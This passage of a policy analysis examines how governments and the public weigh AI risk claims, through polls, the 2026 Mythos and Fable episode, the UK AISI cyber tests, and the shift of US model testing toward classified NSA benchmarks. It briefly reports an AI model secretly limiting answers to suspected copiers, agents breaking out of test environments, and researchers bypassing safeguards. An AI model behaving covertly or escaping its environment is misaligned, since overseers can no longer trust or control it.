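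Only students and doctors took part in the experiments that varied the named source of a claim. The experiments on officials did not vary the source. None of these experiments dealt with AI risks or attributed a claim to an intelligence agency.

### Whom the public would trust with AI

Polls about AI usually ask who should control it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report a survey of 2,000 US adults by the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. When asked how important it is that someone monitors the most capable systems for safety, 78% gave a score of at least 6 out of 10. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often answered "none of the above". Among those who did choose from the list, more than half picked a partnership between several countries or between government and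 business. Private firms and the US government each had moderate support, and the list had no separate option for the military or for scientists.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a lack of opinion, but someone who distrusts every option would also choose it. The other answers partly reflect what people want from AI policy. Respondents who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms. Those more worried about Chinese leadership in AI tended to favour private firms and the US government.

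An older poll comes closer to comparing the three kinds of source. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 US adults in June 2018. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, compared with 49% for the US military and 44% for technology companies. Intelligence organisations also ranked slightly below researchers and the military. When asked about managing AI in the public's interest, 41% had that much confidence in technology companies but only 26% in the federal government. People also trusted "tech companies" more than any of the big firms by name, so a question about the industry as a whole may not show how they see the particular firm making a claim. The poll predates ChatGPT by more than four years, so it is a poor guide to current opinion.

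Even a current poll of this kind would be weak evidence of whose warnings people believe. To believe an institution's warning, people only have to think that it knows the facts and isn't inventing the danger, whereas trusting it to manage AI means expecting it to be capable, well-intentioned and accountable for years to come. A voter who wants to keep powerful AI out of companies' hands might for that reason believe a company that calls its own model dangerous. Another might trust the army to keep a system secure but doubt that officers understand how the system behaves.

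Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, measured trust and perceived risk separately in a 2023 US survey. Support for regulating AI was higher among people who trusted the government more and lower among those who trusted AI companies more. People who trust a company may be less supportive of regulation because they think the risk is small, or because they think it is large but the company will handle it. The survey didn't test whether people believed a claim more when it came from an institution they trusted.

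A person who trusts scientists on AI could find scientists to support very different views of which risks matter. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction, as their greatest worry. More of them named malicious use, misinformation or the loss of jobs.

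### From one reader to a government

These results concern individual readers, but in government a claim often reaches the minister through an adviser. Vivalt and Coville note that senior officials often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like those in the study's sample. The adviser then judges the source, and the minister has to decide whether to trust the adviser. If the adviser's summary leaves out where a figure came from, the minister can't discount it, and a distrusted company's claim may persuade the minister more than it did the adviser. This would resemble the sleeper effect but happen much faster. But a ministry keeps files, so someone can look up the source again, which the Yale students couldn't do.

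Officials also start with positions of their own, and among the Yale students, prior agreement with an article mattered about as much as a trusted source. Of those who already agreed, 72% thought the facts justified the article's conclusion when the source was trusted and 51% when it wasn't. Among those who disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50% and 37%. A ministry that has publicly defended a policy has more to lose by changing its position than a student does, so the source may matter less to it.

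It is unclear how far this applies to officials. The Brazilian mayors showed little tendency to favour results that confirmed their views, but experimenters found that ideology did bias staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry in this way. The subject may explain the difference, since people have fewer political reasons to resist a result about young children's test scores. AI regulation is probably closer to the subjects that provoke ideological bias.

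In the experiments on source labels, people judged a source once, while officials may deal with the same company for years. Officials can compare the company's past claims with what happened, which should give them a better basis for trust than a doctor has on seeing the words "drug company". Checking past claims is less useful for warnings about rare disasters, because if no disaster follows, the warning may have been false or the precautions may have worked.

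Familiarity may also produce trust that the source hasn't earned. In the Dutch study, psychiatrists who had recently received a visit from a drug company's representative rated the trial 0.6 points more credible than the others did. The 14 who had received company funding rated it 1.3 points higher. This doesn't prove that contact made them more trusting, because less sceptical doctors may be more willing to accept visits and money. But the difference is larger than any effect the study found from disclosing who paid for the trial.

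Government officials also usually decide in groups. In the experiments with World Bank and British aid staff, discussion appeared to reduce some of the errors that people made alone. But those participants had no departments to represent. If a technology ministry works closely with AI companies and a defence ministry with intelligence agencies, each may trust the source it knows best, and the decision may depend on which ministry has more power.

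## Anthropic's Mythos models: a company's warning, a government test and foreign reactions

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said its newest model was too dangerous for general release. Over the next three months, governments learned about the same family of models from Anthropic, a British government test, independent analysts and other firms that had tried to bypass the safeguards.

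### What Anthropic claimed and what outsiders could check

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview as a model that could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, all unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

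Outsiders could check only a small part of Anthropic's claims. The company described three examples, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers had already patched all three, so anyone could examine them. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the document is released, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic already had the document when it published the hash. Withholding the details was reasonable because they would have helped attackers before a fix was ready, but it left officials in much the same position as when an ally's intelligence agency gives them a conclusion without the evidence.

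Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to fix their own code before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use.

Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back, which made its warning more credible. But the company also stood to gain. After their free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) the model processed and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic also said in the announcement that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States to keep a decisive lead in AI, which is an argument for policies that help American AI companies.

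The US government had reasons to discount what Anthropic told it. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first US business to receive that label. The trade publication MeriTalk noted that Anthropic was in two legal disputes with the government while briefing officials on Mythos. A company in that position might well want to show officials that they needed it.

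### What UK AISI's test confirmed

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on its own tasks, so a mistake in Anthropic's tests would not have affected the institute's results, although it still depended on the company for access. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos did about as well as its rivals on easier exercises.

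The harder test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

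| Model | Company network, completed | Industrial network, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version in the April report | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, version in the May report | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six completions could be luck, because two equally capable versions would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer version's completions of the second simulation, which no model had finished before, are better evidence of improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, identifies the newer version as the one that Anthropic's partners had received in April. If so, the institute's first report understated the capabilities of the model they already had.

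UK AISI couldn't say from the test whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The simulated networks were small and had no defenders or security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also gave it access to the network and told it to attack. But the institute's cap on computing made the model look weaker than it was, since its results were still improving when it reached the cap.

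The test confirmed that Mythos could carry out a long attack on a weak network without human help, and did so better than earlier models. The test didn't cover whether Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in real software. GPT-5.5 soon matched the first result, so the danger wasn't unique to Anthropic. Anthropic had predicted that such capabilities would spread before long.

### Whether Mythos was ahead of the trend

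Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, thought Mythos was near the existing trend. UK AISI's results looked more like a jump in cyber skills. In February it had estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above that trend. The institute wouldn't say whether this was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. The two models completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure their limits.

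Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most thorough independent check of the claim. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and put the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Part of the public disagreement came from people who had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Marcus could be right about general ability even if Mythos was ahead on hacking.

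The index mostly measures how well a model exploits flaws that someone has already found. It is less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, counts of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given out up to $100 million in free use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if that much had been spent on it. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as highly as elite human researchers.

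Not all of this evidence is independent of Anthropic. One of the tests that most raised Mythos in the index is the company's own, and several of the favourable reviews came from partners that it had given the model to. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'", which is much weaker than Anthropic's claim but would still justify some of the precautions.

### How governments responded in the spring

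The White House favoured deregulating AI until Mythos appeared. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Ferren, a former Defense Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls what followed a "remarkable about-face". Ferren writes that the administration wanted American companies and agencies to repair as much software as possible before adversaries had similar models. Anthropic had made the same case in April. President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, and Anthropic says it worked closely with officials for ten weeks while they developed the approach behind the order.

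It's hard to tell from this whether officials believed the company or confirmed its claims themselves. An administration official told the news site Axios in June that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, but the report mentions no test behind that judgement. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next model. Any evidence the agency had is not public. Days after the executive order, officials also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

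The link between evidence and official advice is clearer in Britain. UK AISI used its own results to urge organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre for help.

Other countries mainly wanted access. The launch partners were all American, and so were the 40 or so software companies that Anthropic added next in consultation with US security agencies. Foreign governments and businesses asked for the model to secure their own systems. Without it, they could not test Anthropic's claims on their own software. Anthropic later gave the US government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company then told officials it had added about 50 more.

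One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. Some news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the episode damaged trust between Anthropic and US security agencies. By then the agencies doubted Anthropic's ability to control who used the model more than they doubted its account of the model.

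Financial authorities also took an interest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response, largely because attacks using Mythos could threaten the financial system. There is less evidence from other countries. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Evaluation*, a brief drawing on Guardian reporting, says that Anthropic had scheduled a briefing for the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and financial regulators from many countries. The brief doesn't show how the regulators viewed the warning.

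Companies routinely give governments briefings like this. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast recorded after these events, OpenAI's Sasha Baker says she talks to governments around the world every day about the uses and risks of AI. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra says his job is to prepare policymakers for what is coming and get the technology to them. Both previously worked on the US National Security Council staff, so some of the officials they brief are probably former colleagues. Chhabra also says he tries to prepare people who do "reporting and analysis". If he means intelligence analysts, their secret assessments of AI risk may be based partly on what a company told them.

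### The charge that the warning was self-serving

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had questioned Anthropic's motives well before Mythos. In a post on 14 October 2025, he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed it for a wave of state AI laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

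Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on a podcast he co-hosts. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Gavin Baker, a guest on the show, claimed to have heard that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to decide, together with the US government, who could use the most powerful AI. Amodei responded on X. Baker's account is second-hand, so it isn't strong evidence of what Amodei believes.

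In June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair process set out in law. It later called for strong rules that apply equally to all frontier AI developers. Such rules could favour Anthropic over start-ups, but a company that sincerely believed its own warning would also ask for them.

The tests are more useful here because they help show whether the warning was accurate, whatever Anthropic's motives were. UK AISI and Epoch AI both found real advances in hacking ability. Officials who dismissed the April announcement as fear-mongering would have missed these advances, but accepting all of it might have led them to overestimate how much better Mythos was than other models at finding flaws. Sacks himself sounded different by June, when officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model. In a post that Herrera and Nolan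 quote, he called the problem serious but easy to resolve.

### The ban of June 2026

Anthropic released that model on 9 June in two forms. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to block requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the launch and that the government hadn't objected.

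Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter. They urged him to tell Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

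Late in the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both abroad and in the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Herrera and Nolan describe the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model.

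The government published little about its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company understood that the concern was Amazon's finding, which it said essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Ferren gives a second reported reason, that unauthorized people had gained access to the restricted models.

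Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic chose to share it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response went far beyond what the report contained. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the ban by fixing the problem or pausing access when officials raised it. The two sides also disagree about the timing. An official described hours of talks early that Friday, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable as a security threat.

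As the cheap-talk model predicts, the administration had taken Anthropic's warning about Mythos seriously but didn't accept its reassurance about Fable. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold Anthropic's models to its cloud customers, so its report went against its own financial interest, which would have made the report more persuasive. But officials were already in dispute with Anthropic, and the National Security Agency reportedly wanted controls before Amazon called, so source credibility may not have decided the matter.

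It is also unclear how much the other five companies added, because Axios doesn't name them or describe what they told officials. The case against Fable was much stronger if each had found a separate weakness than if they were only passing on Amazon's finding.

### How the ban ended

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained an extra filter to block Amazon's method. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the filter stops the method in over 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless requests. The company also repeated Amazon's work with other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in the report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but if the results are right, the method gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

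Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A government laboratory's verdict should be more credible than the company's own, but Anthropic is the one reporting this verdict. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's public statement was much vaguer. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

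In the same announcement Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them. This should make officials less dependent on the company's own claims about its models, though they will be relying on its resources to check those claims.

Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer than American ones. The government approved a set of US organisations on 26 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was then still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

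### What allies concluded

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke about the ban on 14 June, the day before the G7 leaders met in France. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes him as saying that the situation could arise from "over-reliance on certain models" and that countries should diversify. He added that nobody had done anything wrong. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, according to Newsday (2026). The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that Carney, a former central banker, likened the risk to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis.

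Carney doesn't mention the United States in those quotations. The news agency report by Gillies and Ma (2026) describes his target as a limited number of American providers, and Ferren writes that he reportedly gave G7 leaders the same warning about US models. That reading is natural because one letter from Washington had just cut off every other country. But Carney was talking about whether allies could count on access to the models. He didn't dispute Anthropic's or the US government's account of how dangerous they were.

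Losing access can still affect what a government believes, because it can't test a model it can't use. Read literally, the order would also have barred UK AISI's foreign staff from the two models, though Anthropic didn't say in either statement whether that happened. Ferren argues that allies won't adopt American models if Washington can withdraw them without warning. He also blames Anthropic, which apologised on 11 June after it emerged that Fable 5 had been secretly limiting its answers to people suspected of trying to copy the technology. A foreign ministry that tested the model during that time could have got a misleading result without knowing it.

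On the last day of the summit, the heads of several AI companies joined a working session of G7 leaders for the first time, according to the G7 Research Group. They discussed access to frontier models and threats to national security. Amodei, who was among them, reportedly urged the leaders not to split over how to regulate AI. Anthropic's best models were still offline because of a ban ordered by one of the governments at the session.

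## The US testing centre: from public reports to classified assessment

Officials had already told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments when Anthropic relayed the centre's praise for Anthropic's safeguards. Over the rest of 2026, control of the centre's work shifted towards the White House, and the National Security Agency (NSA) gained the main say over which models count as dangerous.

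### A civilian tester

The Biden administration set up the centre as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but its main role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

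CAISI relied on voluntary agreements under which developers let it test new models before and after release, because it couldn't demand access. Its staff looked for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and published some of their findings. In late 2024, for example, the US and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and released joint reports. CAISI later published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's.

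The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not cover other frontier developers. Officials could therefore stop publishing test results without changing a law or breaking a contract.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but he lasted only days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Some officials also blamed the administration's feud with the company, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal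 article. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's more neutral account, in which a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction while he was still being onboarded.

If the Post is right, the White House rejected a source because of where he used to work, before he had published any findings in the job. Doing this routinely would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because they learned it at the companies that build them.

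Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

### What the June order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls it a scaled-back version of a draft he had rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns.

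The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives several departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations. The process also sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

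The same departments had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" gets it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to help secure critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, so the government's head start over the public could be longer. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release.

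The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order for leaving release decisions to the companies. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it creates. Ten days after the order, the administration used export-control law to force Anthropic's newest models offline, which gave other developers reason to wonder what would happen if they declined to take part.

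The classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The order does not require secrecy about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it evades its developer's control.

### The instruction to stop publishing

The week after Trump signed the order, unnamed sources told the Journal that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. In May, the White House had already made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

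The sources mostly described a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and some were upset that the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In the Hindustan Times version of the article, nobody claims that CAISI's findings were wrong or had helped an attacker. The instruction is therefore weak evidence that officials distrusted CAISI's work.

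The pause in publishing also lasted longer than its stated reason would suggest. An official said on 3 August that the framework was finished, yet the centre was still not publishing in November. The agencies may have had more to do before they considered the order implemented, but the administration hasn't publicly explained the delay.

CAISI had supporters in Congress and industry. In a June letter, the Republican senator Ted Budd praised its research and cited its report on DeepSeek (Budd, 2026). He sent copies to the NSA's director, the White House chief of staff and three cabinet members. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*).

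In June, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more money and responsibilities. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and had good relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI's realistic alternative was testing under the NSA, and analysts told the Journal that companies might fear national-security officials would slow their releases. OpenAI may have backed CAISI because it preferred the tester it already knew, or because it wanted strong public testing, even though asking for more government testing seems to go against its own interest.

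### Closer to the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named using his preferred term for AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose office oversees the US intelligence agencies, in charge of coordinating AI policy. By then CAISI had become CAISSI.

A week later The Information, a technology news site, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to the Reuters summary on CNA, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around the time of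 Burns's removal.

AP's report of 8 November partly confirms this. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer AP's specific questions. Both reports describe a change in the same direction, but neither shows that anyone has altered a finding.

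AP also put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. With so little money, the centre would struggle to check many models in depth even if it were free to publish.

In December the administration turned to auditors that the companies would hire. Six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and said they would aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) don't include publishing the auditors' findings. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, had already asked in AP's report what role was left for government testing if companies were also being encouraged to run or buy their own tests.

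### What a classified test changes

In a classified evaluation of an AI model, government rules keep the methods or results secret. A laboratory can hide its test questions, so that developers can't train their models on the answers, and still publish every score. Under the order, both the questions and the threshold appear to be secret, and officials decide who sees the results.

When CAISI published a report, every reader got the same findings at the same time, including Congress, rival companies and foreign governments. Under the order, agencies will share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't mention the public or foreign governments, and it lets officials decide which researchers qualify. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but they can't freely discuss them with outside experts, who might notice a problem the members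 had missed.

When assessments are classified, outsiders also lose the chance to find mistakes. The UK AISI report on Mythos gave the number of attempts and explained that the simulated networks had no defenders, so readers could judge how impressive the result was and how far to trust it. A classified test may have the same weaknesses, but only people with a security clearance and access to the file can point them out. Finding some errors takes more than a full report. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that an agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake along the way, which testers will miss unless they look at every step.

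The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a policy memo on the order. The memo describes two ways such a test can fail. The test can flag a harmless model, which delays the developer and wastes the government's time, or it can clear a dangerous one. A developer has much more reason to complain about the first mistake than to report the second, which outside researchers would be most useful for catching.

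Allies may still receive the results through intelligence channels. The United States shares a great deal of intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and an NSA assessment could give their governments more detail than a public report would. Other countries would probably get a summary or nothing. Even a close ally might have to promise not to pass the results on, so its intelligence agency could know about a danger that its AI testers and regulators don't. Little is publicly known about how foreign testing institutes have reacted to the change.

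A developer can argue with officials in private, but the order sets out no appeal process and states that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. The memo points out that developers can't see what the benchmark tests or check whether the NSA applies it equally to their competitors. They could publish their own results, but these would look self-serving, and the NSA could say that its test measured something else. Since the framework is voluntary, the surest way to avoid a bad result is not to submit the model. The memo warns that the government might then not see the models that worry it most.

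### Arguments for secrecy

A detailed report on how a model broke into a network can help someone else do the same, because it might show which attacks work, which safeguards fail and how much computing power an attacker needs. Anthropic withheld the details of most flaws that Mythos found for this reason. The argument for secrecy is strong for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it applies more to methods than to scores or general conclusions.

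Security agencies also know things that a civilian laboratory doesn't. The NSA defends some of the government's most sensitive systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it could build a more realistic test than UK AISI's and compare a model's abilities with those hostile states already have. It couldn't publish much of that comparison without revealing what it knows about those states. A realistic secret test might well give officials better information than an unrealistic public one.

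The third argument is about influence. Some people told AP that moving the centre's officials closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. A small office inside a standards agency can produce excellent reports that no senior official reads. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the technical work will get. The $10 million figure dates from November, so any extra money from being closer to the White House had yet to appear.

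Secrecy also creates a security risk. According to the same briefing, gathering sensitive details about models into federal systems could make those systems a target.

### Arguments against secrecy

Critics worry most that officials could change or bury a finding. The administration wants American AI companies to dominate, so a report that a leading American model is dangerous would be awkward for it. Critics cited by AP fear that the White House could mute such findings in deference to the industry. Political pressure could also make findings harsher, since the administration has fought with Anthropic and might welcome a bad result for the company's models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told AP that the government should openly explain decisions of such public importance.

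Suspicion of interference makes an honest test result less useful, even if nobody interferes. In a hypothetical example, an allied government knows that 100 of every 1,000 new models have a dangerous capability. A US test clears 810 of the 900 harmless models and 20 of the 100 dangerous ones. If the ally hears the true results, a cleared model has a 20 in 830 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.4%.

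If officials overrule half of the bad results and announce that those models passed too, the announcements cover 855 harmless models and 60 dangerous ones. The chance that a model announced as passing is dangerous then rises to about 6.6%. An ally that thinks honest and altered reporting are equally likely should estimate the chance at about 4.6%. Even if the testers and officials are all honest, the announcement is much less reassuring when the ally can't rule out interference. Publishing the test would help the ally rule out interference.

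A missing report also becomes harder to interpret. It is a bad sign only if the centre was free to publish one. If the centre publishes nothing about any model, the public can't infer anything from the lack of a report on a particular model. Officials can still release only some conclusions, and the public won't know what they have left out.

At the December meeting, according to the White House, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the codes that protect banking and private messages. The brief CNA report mentions no evidence for this assessment. A foreign central bank relying only on that report couldn't tell whether the NSA had checked the discoveries itself or had accepted the companies' account.

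A sceptical government can look for reasons to disagree with published results and, if it has access to the model, repeat the test. With a secret assessment, it has to rely on its opinion of the agency and of the president the agency serves. Published results may still be wrong, and foreign governments may not believe them.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a US non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, is trying to get the framework's rules published. The group requested them from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the companies taking part and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It explicitly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

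The administration hasn't claimed that the framework is classified. The complaint quotes an unnamed White House official who told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government had already shared the framework with selected AI companies, whose own products would be tested under its rules, but not with the public or, according to the complaint, Congress.

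The complaint argues that this prevents Congress from overseeing the programme, whose terms it hasn't seen, and courts from reviewing decisions they can't identify. It also argues that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for models that break out of their test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and that a company that fails to become a trusted partner can't find out why.

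According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), no agency had produced any records three weeks after the requests. Cairncross's office had said only that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group asked the court to order the agencies to hand over the records or justify withholding them by 30 September.

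These filings give one side's account of the dispute, and Protect Democracy has strong views about the administration. But the group doesn't oppose government testing, and its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says that frontier models should face rigorous safety and security tests. Even a complete victory wouldn't make any test results public, because the group didn't ask for them. But it could reveal who receives the results and whether a developer can object to them, which would help foreign governments judge how far to trust the process.

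The framework also leaves out open models. According to the group's page, it applies to models whose developers don't release their code. The secrecy therefore covers the models outsiders are least able to check, since researchers can download and test an open model themselves but depend on the developer or the government for information about an unreleased closed one.

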